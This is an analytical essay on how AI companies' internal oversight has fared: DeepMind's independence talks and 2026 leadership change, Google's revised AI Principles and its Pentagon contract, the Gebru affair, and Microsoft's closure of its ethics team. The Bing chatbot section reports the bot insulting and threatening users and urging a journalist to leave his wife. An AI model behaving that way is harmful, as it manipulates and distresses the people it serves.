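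Google rejected the proposed nine-member board, under which it would have lost control of a valuable company. Because the board never existed, nobody can know whether it would have stopped a profitable product that its members thought dangerous. OpenAI's board gave way after dismissing a popular chief executive, but that is weak evidence that DeepMind's would have done the same, because DeepMind's chief executive would have been among the new structure's strongest supporters. Google's refusal also suggests that the internal checks companies adopt may be weaker than those proposed to them, since owners can turn down the strongest ones before anyone outside hears of them. The safety board promised in 2014 is worse evidence for self-regulation, because Google and DeepMind created it and then let it lapse.

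### The merger and the change of leadership

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. The new unit, Google DeepMind, was a division of Google responsible for AI across the company.

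The merger ended what remained of DeepMind's separate existence, but it also made Hassabis more powerful. He had led a research company that lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and he now led development of Gemini, the models behind Google's most important products. An independent DeepMind might have had a better governance structure but much less effect on what Google released, which complicates the argument that the founders should have held out for independence.

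On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over with the title of senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. In staff messages that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis both presented the change as Hassabis's choice. Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over daily operations to concentrate on "the big picture", and Pichai said the two had long discussed such a role.

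At the time, Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, was months late, and the company had lost several prominent researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news.

Three anonymous DeepMind engineers told Nolan for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that the lack of a new chief executive meant a loss of independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

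A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to Mountain View, telling Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. The spokesperson also called Hassabis's new role an expanded one.

The engineers and the spokesperson may both be right. Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind for 13 years and could well protect its researchers from interference. The formal change was also smaller than the headlines suggested, since Hassabis already ran a division of a company that Pichai led. But research autonomy will continue only if Pichai and Kavukcuoglu think it useful. They can reduce it without the approval of a court, a shareholder or an independent director, and the founders had spent years trying to change that arrangement.

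Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean told the New York Times, Nolan reports, that a team outside a public company can make decisions that don't serve the company's purest financial interests. Alphabet became a founding investor and agreed to supply computing power. Google thus helped Dean get some of the freedom it had refused DeepMind, but he was starting a new company, so Google did not have to give up one it already owned. Founders who want a strong internal check seem much more likely to get it before they sell than afterwards.

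### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis came to think the long negotiation had been the wrong approach. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said, in remarks Kirsch quotes in the LessWrong post. He called the talks a "trustless negotiation", meaning that each side looks for legal protection because it expects the other to break its word. He decided to put the same energy into building trust with Google's leaders.

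There are good reasons for this view. The formal oversight promised in the 2014 sale amounted to a safety board that met once. OpenAI's directors had far more legal authority and still lost. An executive whom the chief executive trusts hears about plans early, while they are still easy to change, and can raise a concern without provoking a crisis. Outside reviewers rarely get that chance, and DeepMind's own health panel had no insight into Alphabet's plans.

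One weakness of relying on trust is that it depends on particular people. DeepMind lost a sympathetic executive when Page left. Hassabis's influence likewise depended on his job, on Pichai's good opinion and on his own judgement staying sound under pressure. Mallaby told Axios that critics have long accused Hassabis of letting his desire to win the race to build AI consume him and distort DeepMind's mission, though Mallaby added that this is typical of successful founders. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with a charter, but they have no way to check whether trust between two executives is working.

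The events of August 2026 count against Hassabis's view, but less than they may seem to. He now advises on models and research, while Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development. Pichai's message gives the chair no power to delay or stop a release. Any protection that came from having Hassabis in charge of the models is therefore weaker, and no outsider had to approve the change. Under the 2016 plan, a new chief executive would presumably have needed the support of at least two independent directors if DeepMind's own members had objected.

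Nothing in the public record suggests that Hassabis lost the post because he resisted an unsafe product. Late models and competition are enough to explain the change, and he says he chose it. He also remains close to Pichai and says they will work together on AGI strategy. An adviser without operational duties may have more time to argue for caution. A clear test would be a dispute in which Hassabis opposed a release and Pichai had to choose, but neither man has disclosed one. Kirsch thinks that trust failed a different test when Google signed a contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, after dropping its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

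Hassabis still wants formal oversight from outside the company. In July 2026, three weeks before he changed jobs, he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay calling for an American standards body for the most advanced AI models. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. AI companies would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted most of its board to be independent, a larger share than the third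 of the seats that independents would have held at DeepMind.

The essay suggests that Hassabis does think structures can matter, so his earlier remark was probably about single companies. He describes the AI industry as being in an intense commercial and geopolitical race that leaves too little time to understand the technology. A board at DeepMind could have slowed DeepMind, but it had no authority over OpenAI, and a rival might have taken the lead. If that reading is right, he has moved towards the critics of self-regulation, since he now wants rules that would bind both his own employer and its competitors.

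His proposal still has a gap that the 2014 arrangement was meant to cover. The standards body would examine models before release, and Eli Tyre, in a reaction collected in the LessWrong post, asked whether a company could escape review by using a model only internally to build more capable ones. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, as Hodson described it, gave a panel control of DeepMind's AGI from the moment it existed, whether or not Google ever sold it.

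## Google's AI principles and the staff who tried to enforce them

DeepMind's founders wanted a legal structure that would keep control of their technology out of Google's hands. Google's own employees asked for something simpler, a written promise. In 2018, after a staff protest, Google adopted AI Principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that rule in February 2025, and in April 2026 it signed a military agreement despite another staff protest.

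### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects in the footage. Most Google employees learned of this in March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo reported it. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". Critics inside the company replied that the military could use the flagged images to choose targets, whatever Google intended.

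About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and publish a policy against ever building warfare technology. Around a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would finish the contract but not renew it in 2019.

Pichai published the AI Principles a week later. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", they excluded weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than the letter had asked for. Pichai wrote that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The reference to a technology's main purpose also left room for general software whose many users might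 include soldiers. Google's managers decided which projects broke the rules, and neither employees nor outsiders had a vote.

That October Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The second reason makes JEDI a weaker example of the principles constraining Google, because the company gave up little by withdrawing if it expected to lose.

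Maven is better evidence. Greene valued the contract at only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. Managers had signed the contract and defended it in public, but within three months they backed down, even though the employees had no formal power to force them to. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, but the employees had achieved their aim of changing Google's conduct.

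### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

In the principles, Google also promised to avoid unfair bias and uphold high scientific standards. Some of the people best qualified to judge whether it was doing so belonged to its Ethical AI team, which Margaret Mitchell had founded and co-led with Timnit Gebru. Gebru was known for research showing that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The team was a responsible-AI team of the academic kind, able to publish and advise but not to stop a product.

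In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell, with the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and several others, wrote a paper about large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that training these models used a great deal of energy, that nobody could properly inspect such large collections for racist and sexist material, and that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding. The subject was commercially sensitive because Google already used a language model in its search engine.

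The two sides agree on most of the sequence of events. Google required researchers to get approval before submitting a paper, and Gebru and her co-authors got it in October. In November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru wanted to know who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions she would agree a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal group for women and their allies, complaining that the company silenced people like her and that its diversity work achieved nothing. On 2 December Kacholia accepted what she called Gebru's resignation, and made it immediate because of the message to the group.

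Gebru has always said that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He said that she and her co-authors had given reviewers a day's notice when the rules required two weeks, and that their paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that managers hardly ever enforced the two-week rule, and that reviewers normally looked for trade secrets rather than gaps in the references. Both accounts may be accurate, because the paper could have had real faults and managers could still have applied a neglected rule because they disliked its subject. Reuters reported that month that Google had begun an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics" and had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one of them, which makes a commercial motive more plausible. Gebru had raised the possibility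 of leaving at a later date, but Google chose the date and gave its own reasons, which is closer to a dismissal than a resignation.

Mitchell then used a script to search her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender. Any employer would take the copying of company files seriously, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google would have treated a less troublesome employee the same way.

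Pichai apologised for the doubts the affair had caused among employees, but not for the decision itself. Dean announced that Google would clarify its review of papers, handle sensitive departures differently and link senior managers' performance reviews to diversity goals. Marian Croak, a respected engineer, took charge of responsible-AI research and said in May 2021 that her group would double to 200 people. Enlarging the team did not in itself give it more authority, and despite these changes a manager could still order researchers to withdraw a paper.

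More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, well over half as many as had opposed Maven, but she did not return. Pichai had been able to satisfy the Maven protesters by cancelling a small contract, without blaming anyone, whereas reinstating Gebru would have meant publicly overruling two of his senior managers. The paper still appeared in March 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", so Google lost two well-known researchers without stopping the criticism.

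### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced a new version of the AI Principles that dropped the list of excluded applications. Google would now proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks, with appropriate human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

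Hassabis and Manyika explained that AI had grown from a specialised research subject into a technology that billions of people used. They said that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on a similar condition, so his signature gave the change some authority, but it also disappointed people who had relied on him.

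The new wording made it much harder for an employee to object. Under the 2018 text, someone who thought a project was a weapon could point to the rule against it. Under the new one, they would have to show that managers had misjudged the benefits and risks, usually without seeing the information the managers had used. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, thinks the new text no longer works as a policy. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he argues that a principle is something a person commits to in advance, so as not to be talked out of it later. He also objects that Hassabis afterwards told staff the principles hadn't changed.

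### Gemini on classified networks

Five months after the revision, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to documents The Intercept obtained by suing the government (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini models. The portal grew from 80,000 daily users at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

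The dispute of 2026 was about classified work. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and according to Turner a memo of 9 January gave them 180 days to agree. Google agreed in April. Nolan (2026) found in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the terms are unusually permissive. They state that Google's technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, added that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that prevented a lawful use.

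The word "lawful" places only a limited restriction on the government. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies may legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance.

On 27 April, employees who believed the talks were still going on released an open letter urging Pichai to refuse. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* counts more than 580 signatures, including those of over 20 directors and vice presidents, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) gives more than 600. The signatories' best argument was practical: because the military keeps its classified networks separate from the internet, Google could not see how Gemini was used there and would have to rely on what the Pentagon told it.

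News of the signed agreement came out almost at once. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, the executive who had announced the 2019 advisory council, defended the agreement the next day. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the company had never told employees it was negotiating, and that many still hadn't heard of the agreement in May. By then the letter had about a thousand signatures.

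Turner had been trying to prevent the agreement since February. He thought Google could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but couldn't ignore a few people it could hardly replace, so he concentrated on Dean, by then chief scientist. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking for his help. In March Dean added his name to a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused similar terms, but Turner saw no sign that Dean had threatened to leave.

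Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for an internal review body. It would have had seven members, two of them from the cloud business, and could have delayed a contract by no more than ten days. Managers could have overruled it, but would have had to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis told him to send the proposal to two senior policy employees. Turner says they never gave him an assessment, though he allows there may have been a legitimate reason he didn't know about. He resigned in June. That month, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had left over the military contracts.

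Turner took part in these events and is angry about how they ended, so his judgements of other people call for some caution. But he gives dates and quotes his own messages, and his account of the contract matches what independent lawyers told Nolan. Google has not explained why it chose these terms.

### The union drive in London

Some of DeepMind's London staff had already concluded that letters were not enough, and in May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan traces their campaign to the removal of the weapons pledge in 2025 and describes the Pentagon agreement as the final straw. The staff also want Google to end its cloud computing work for the Israeli government. Computer Weekly reported that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind voted for the move, but Fortune (2026) noted that DeepMind's employees in general had not been balloted.

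Google declined on 20 May and offered talks through a public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After the talks, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The application asks the committee to confirm that the unions have enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's report. John Chadfield of the CWU said that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

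At the start of December, the organisers expected a vote among about 1,200 staff soon, but Steinhorn (2026) gives no date in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Her article appeared in a newsletter published by The Worker Agency and is openly sympathetic to the union.

Winning the ballot would not give staff control over military contracts. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, but Google's lawyers say a recognised union may bargain only over such matters as hours and holiday pay. Their argument is fairly strong, because when the committee orders recognition, British law requires an employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and anything more needs the employer's consent. But a union would give employees an organisation that managers could not dissolve, and perhaps the ability to strike, neither of which they had under the checks Google created for itself.

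One resignation had a quicker effect. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October because of its military contracts. She also made public a clause in her employment contract that barred her from criticising DeepMind for life. According to Steinhorn, Google is now considering amending these clauses, including for people who have already signed them. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits Liguori with helping to force the reversal. The change was a small concession for Google, however, and the military contracts stayed in place.

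### Why the second protest failed

In the spring of 2018 Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees, so the 4,000 who opposed Maven were nearly 5% of the workforce. By 2026 it had more than 180,000, and a thousand signatures represented just over 0.5%. Google's secrecy probably accounts for part of the difference, since employees who hadn't heard of the letter couldn't sign it. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had learned from that episode and closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise.

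The labour market had also changed. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) shows that many staff were worried about layoffs that summer, and people who fear for their jobs are less likely to threaten to quit. But Google was paying some leading AI researchers large bonuses to stay. Turner's plan made sense in the market for those researchers, but it depended on people who had built their careers at Google and had a great deal to lose by confronting it.

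The money at stake had grown, but not enough to explain much. The best guide to the value of the 2026 agreement is the July 2025 contract, which was worth up to $200 million. That was over twenty times what Greene said Maven was worth, but only about 0.06% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. Google had more to lose in its other government business, which included a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion that it had shared with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle since 2022.

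Google could also say in 2026 that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. In August, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that models from xAI and OpenAI were joining Google's on GenAI.mil. A refusal by Google alone would have deprived the Pentagon of little. But Microsoft and Amazon were also selling to the military in 2018, and Google still left Maven. Turner had hoped that the Pentagon might have to compromise if Google joined Anthropic in refusing. Google did not refuse, so nobody knows whether he was right.

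Political pressure was probably the most important change. Generals and politicians had criticized Google for withdrawing from Maven, but it had faced no formal penalty. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop using its products, so Google could see what penalty it might face if it refused. Google was also fighting antitrust cases brought by the same government.

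Even this does not fully explain the terms Google accepted. OpenAI signed under the same pressure, and Bullock thought its contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, whereas Google's gave none. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, and that other parts might undo the guarantee. If OpenAI did get better terms, Google could presumably have asked for them. Its withdrawal from Maven is one possible reason it did not. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had backed out once before. Google may have felt it had to offer more as a result, in which case the employees' victory in 2018 made the next protest harder to win.

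### May a company change its own rules?

Google has a reasonable case for the revision. It wrote the 2018 principles in a few months, under pressure, when military AI mostly meant software that recognised objects in pictures. A rule about a technology's main purpose doesn't fit Gemini very well, because Gemini can summarise a report or write code for any customer. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also persuaded many people who had disliked military work that democracies needed better weapons. Google's managers could fairly ask why about 4,000 employees in 2018 should bind the company for ever, when elected governments decide what armies may do.

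Google also made the change publicly. Hassabis and Manyika signed it and explained their reasons more than a year before the classified agreement, so employees had time to object or leave, and customers could take their business elsewhere. Changing the policy openly was much better than leaving a promise on a website while quietly breaking it. Companies would also be foolish to write strict policies if they could never revise them.

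Google announced the change, but it didn't need anyone's permission to make it. The staff who relied on the pledge had no vote on its removal, and Google did not offer them a substitute such as outside review. Google was open about the general principle, which it published in 2025, but it then negotiated the most important application of it without telling the people who built the model. Its argument from openness would be much stronger if it had told them about the talks in February 2026.

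Google still has some limits under the revised policy. Turner reports that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, and he counts this in Google's favour. A reviewer can recognise a drone contract as military work and reject it, but has almost nothing to examine in a licence for any lawful purpose, because the Pentagon will decide later how to use the technology and will use it on networks Google cannot see.

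## Microsoft's closure of its ethics and society team

In March 2023, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which helped engineers apply the company's AI rules. Microsoft left the rules themselves in place, whereas Google's managers rewrote the rule that their staff had relied on. Microsoft was quickly adding OpenAI's models to its products at the time, so the closure looked like a clear case of commercial pressure overriding an internal check. Microsoft said the work was continuing elsewhere in the company, with more people.

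### The layers of oversight

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) dates the company's oldest AI oversight body, a committee called Aether, to 2017. Aether brought together researchers and engineers to study problems such as fairness and advise senior executives. The Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, writes the company's rules for AI and leads reviews of "sensitive uses", meaning projects that could affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights.

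Aether's advice sometimes cost Microsoft sales. Eric Horvitz, who then directed the company's research laboratories, told a conference in April 2018 that "significant sales have been cut off" because of the committee's recommendations. He did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue the company gave up.

The ethics and society team worked more closely with product designers. A former employee told the technology newsletter Platformer that people would read the office's principles and not know how they applied, so the team showed them and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine the harm a product might do. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers.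 Nothing in the article suggests that the team could block a release.

### From thirty people to none

In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the decision. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider because the team was concerned about the harm Microsoft did to society. Montgomery refused, saying the pressures remained the same. He said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and most of its members moved to other parts of the company.

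On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The company was laying off 10,000 people, a little under 5% of its staff. There is no comparable recording of the reasons for this second decision, and Montgomery's remarks in October were only about the first. Saving money alone is not a convincing reason, because seven salaries were negligible for a company that had made about $73 billion in profit in its previous financial year. But managers looking for jobs to cut may well start with a small team whose work other people can apparently do, and the reorganisation had left ethics and society in that position.

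In 2022, in one of its last projects, the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team warned that this could harm artists and Microsoft's brand, and suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work to people who searched for their name.

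Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in a few test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both statements may be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes. The proposal to block names was practical. About a year later, OpenAI designed its next image model, DALL-E 3, to refuse requests for pictures in a living artist's style.

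### The launch of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. The launch went badly, but the closure cannot explain why, because Microsoft did not close the team until a month later. The team had already shrunk to about seven people, though, so the launch tested the rest of the company's oversight process. Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, and Google had announced its own chatbot the day before the launch.

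Within days users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted and threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist who talked to it for two hours, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft said long conversations could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, then relaxed the limits over the following weeks.

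Microsoft had received some warning. In late 2022, users in India, where the company had tested a version of the chatbot, complained on one of its forums that the chatbot was rude. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had run tests in India without approval from a safety board that it and OpenAI had set up to review such releases. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, then confirmed that some had. Bypassing the board is a more serious failure than the chatbot's rudeness, because a board cannot restrain a company that releases a model to the public before consulting it.

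Other parts of the process worked better. Microsoft had opened the chatbot to a limited group first, and it corrected the worst behaviour quickly. The episode also did Microsoft little commercial harm, since by early March Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new. It is impossible to know whether a full ethics and society team would have foreseen the trouble, but its members specialised in imagining uses that a product's designers had not planned for, such as a journalist talking to a search engine for two hours.

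### Counting the people

Asked about the closure, Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, took this to mean that the product teams now had enough such people of their own. Microsoft's statement was looser, describing these people as accountable "along with all of us at Microsoft".

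In May 2023 Microsoft said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. A year later it reported that the total had passed 400 by the end of 2023, up 16.6% in six months, and that more than half were full-time. If Microsoft counted the same way both times, the full-time staff grew from 129 to more than 200, a larger increase than in the total. That increase of at least 70 people is more than twice the size of the ethics and society team at its peak, when it had 30.

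Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) pointed out that the additional members included existing employees as well as new recruits, so only part of the growth came from hiring. Center for AI Policy's *Who’s Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) estimated that the 400 amounted to about 300 full-time jobs, or about 4% of the 7,133 AI employees that an outside count had found at Microsoft in March 2023. The advocacy group called this share an upper limit, because Microsoft had presumably hired more AI staff since.

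A higher percentage would be weak evidence of better oversight, because the people counted do very different jobs. Some attack a model to find its weaknesses, some write policy, and others are "champions", employees in product groups who help colleagues follow the rules, often alongside their main work. Adding fifty champions may slightly improve many products without giving anyone the authority to block one. A company could also double its responsible-AI staff and still have fewer of them for each product if it released three times as many products.

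Microsoft's later reports no longer give a staff total in their sections on governance and emphasise the number of reviews instead. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) counts more than 1,300 generative AI projects that teams submitted for expert guidance in 2024. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly 2,500 for the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day, as well as more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. The increase shows that the process reaches more of the company's products, but it could equally mean that reviewers spend less time on each.

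### Who can delay a launch

Formally, the reviewers now have more power than the ethics and society team did. Senior experts can set requirements that a product must meet before launch, and Microsoft forbids some uses of AI altogether. When the experts find a gap, according to the 2024 report, they work with product teams and company leaders to "agree on further mitigations". The report does not explain who decides if they cannot agree. Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, jointly lead the Responsible AI Council, which is above the reviewers. Scott's position there can help the reviewers, because an executive with his authority can make engineers listen. But he was also one of the two people whose demand for speed Montgomery had cited in October 2022.

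The reports contain good evidence that reviews change products:

- Before releasing a voice feature for its Copilot assistant in 2024, Microsoft added a mechanism to block speech that strayed too far from the approved voices, so that Copilot would not imitate real people.
- Reviewers of Smart Impression, which drafts summaries for radiologists, required safeguards. The team left the feature off by default and made a doctor approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record.
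- Microsoft AI, the division that the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman left his later start-up, Inflection AI, to run in 2024, tightened the child-safety filter on an image generator even though this blocked some harmless pictures.

All three products still went on sale. The three reports' sections on release decisions don't give the number of launches that reviewers delayed or refused. Such a number would need careful interpretation, because a low one could mean that teams fix their products early or drop bad ideas before review. A few descriptions of launches that Microsoft postponed against a product team's wishes would be better evidence of the reviewers' authority than the total number of cases.

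Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found in his own tests that the company's image generator, called Copilot Designer by 2024, produced violent and sexual pictures. He asked Microsoft to withdraw it. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI and kept the product available, and in March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. After CNBC reported on his letter, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about.

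In June 2024, Microsoft postponed Recall, an AI feature for Windows, days before its release. Recall regularly takes pictures of a user's screen so that the user can search them later. The delay was embarrassing because Recall was a main selling point of a new range of computers. Microsoft had already announced the feature and set a release date when outside security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the stored data.

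### The Israeli military's use of Azure

Outsiders also prompted the clearest case of a Microsoft review reversing a decision. For months, employees had protested against the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, during the war in Gaza. The New Arab reports that a dozen were fired or arrested. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or had broken the company's terms of service.

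On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Smith (2025) told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because it had promised not to look at customers' data.

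That promise limits how well any cloud company can enforce its rules, but it does not fully explain why the earlier review found nothing. The evidence Smith described in September came from Microsoft's own business records, such as those showing how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft could have examined such records in May, although its reviewers may not have known what to look for until the newspaper told them.

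Microsoft also gave up little by this decision, since it kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to the Guardian report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon. By the time Microsoft enforced its rule, the unit had probably stopped needing the service.

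The review led to wider changes. *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on military and security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns.

### A check lost or moved?

Montgomery said in October 2022 that the central team was handing its responsibilities to the product teams, and Microsoft's present structure partly supports his claim. Each division has a vice president who is responsible for its compliance, and champions who advise its engineers. But an adviser inside a product team works for managers who want to release the product, and may find it harder to tell them that it is a bad idea.

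The Office of Responsible AI has some of the independence that such advisers lack, and its reviews have expanded greatly since 2023. So Microsoft moved most of the ethics and society team's practical work elsewhere, and probably improved on it. But it seems to have lost a central group that had time, before a launch was near, to think about a product's wider effects, such as what an image generator would do to artists' livelihoods. Former members told Platformer that the company's leaders had become less interested in such long-term thinking as they tried to release AI tools faster than their rivals.

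The closure is fairly weak evidence for the general conclusion because the team never had the power to refuse anything. The October recording is stronger evidence, since in it a manager tells staff that the company is breaking up most of their team because its leaders want to move faster.

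## Meta's responsible-AI teams and product risk reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also closed two teams that looked for harm in its products, one in 2022 and the other in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds shares with extra votes that give him a majority, so the company could close the teams without anyone else's consent. Meta also reviews products for risks before release, and a US government order requires part of that review. Its record can therefore be used to compare voluntary checks with a compulsory one at the same company.

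### Two teams that Meta closed

The Responsible Innovation team had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethicists. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*, they worked with product teams and consulted academics, privacy specialists and users about the harm new features might do. For example, PC Gamer reports that they advised against letting people filter potential partners by race on Facebook's dating service.

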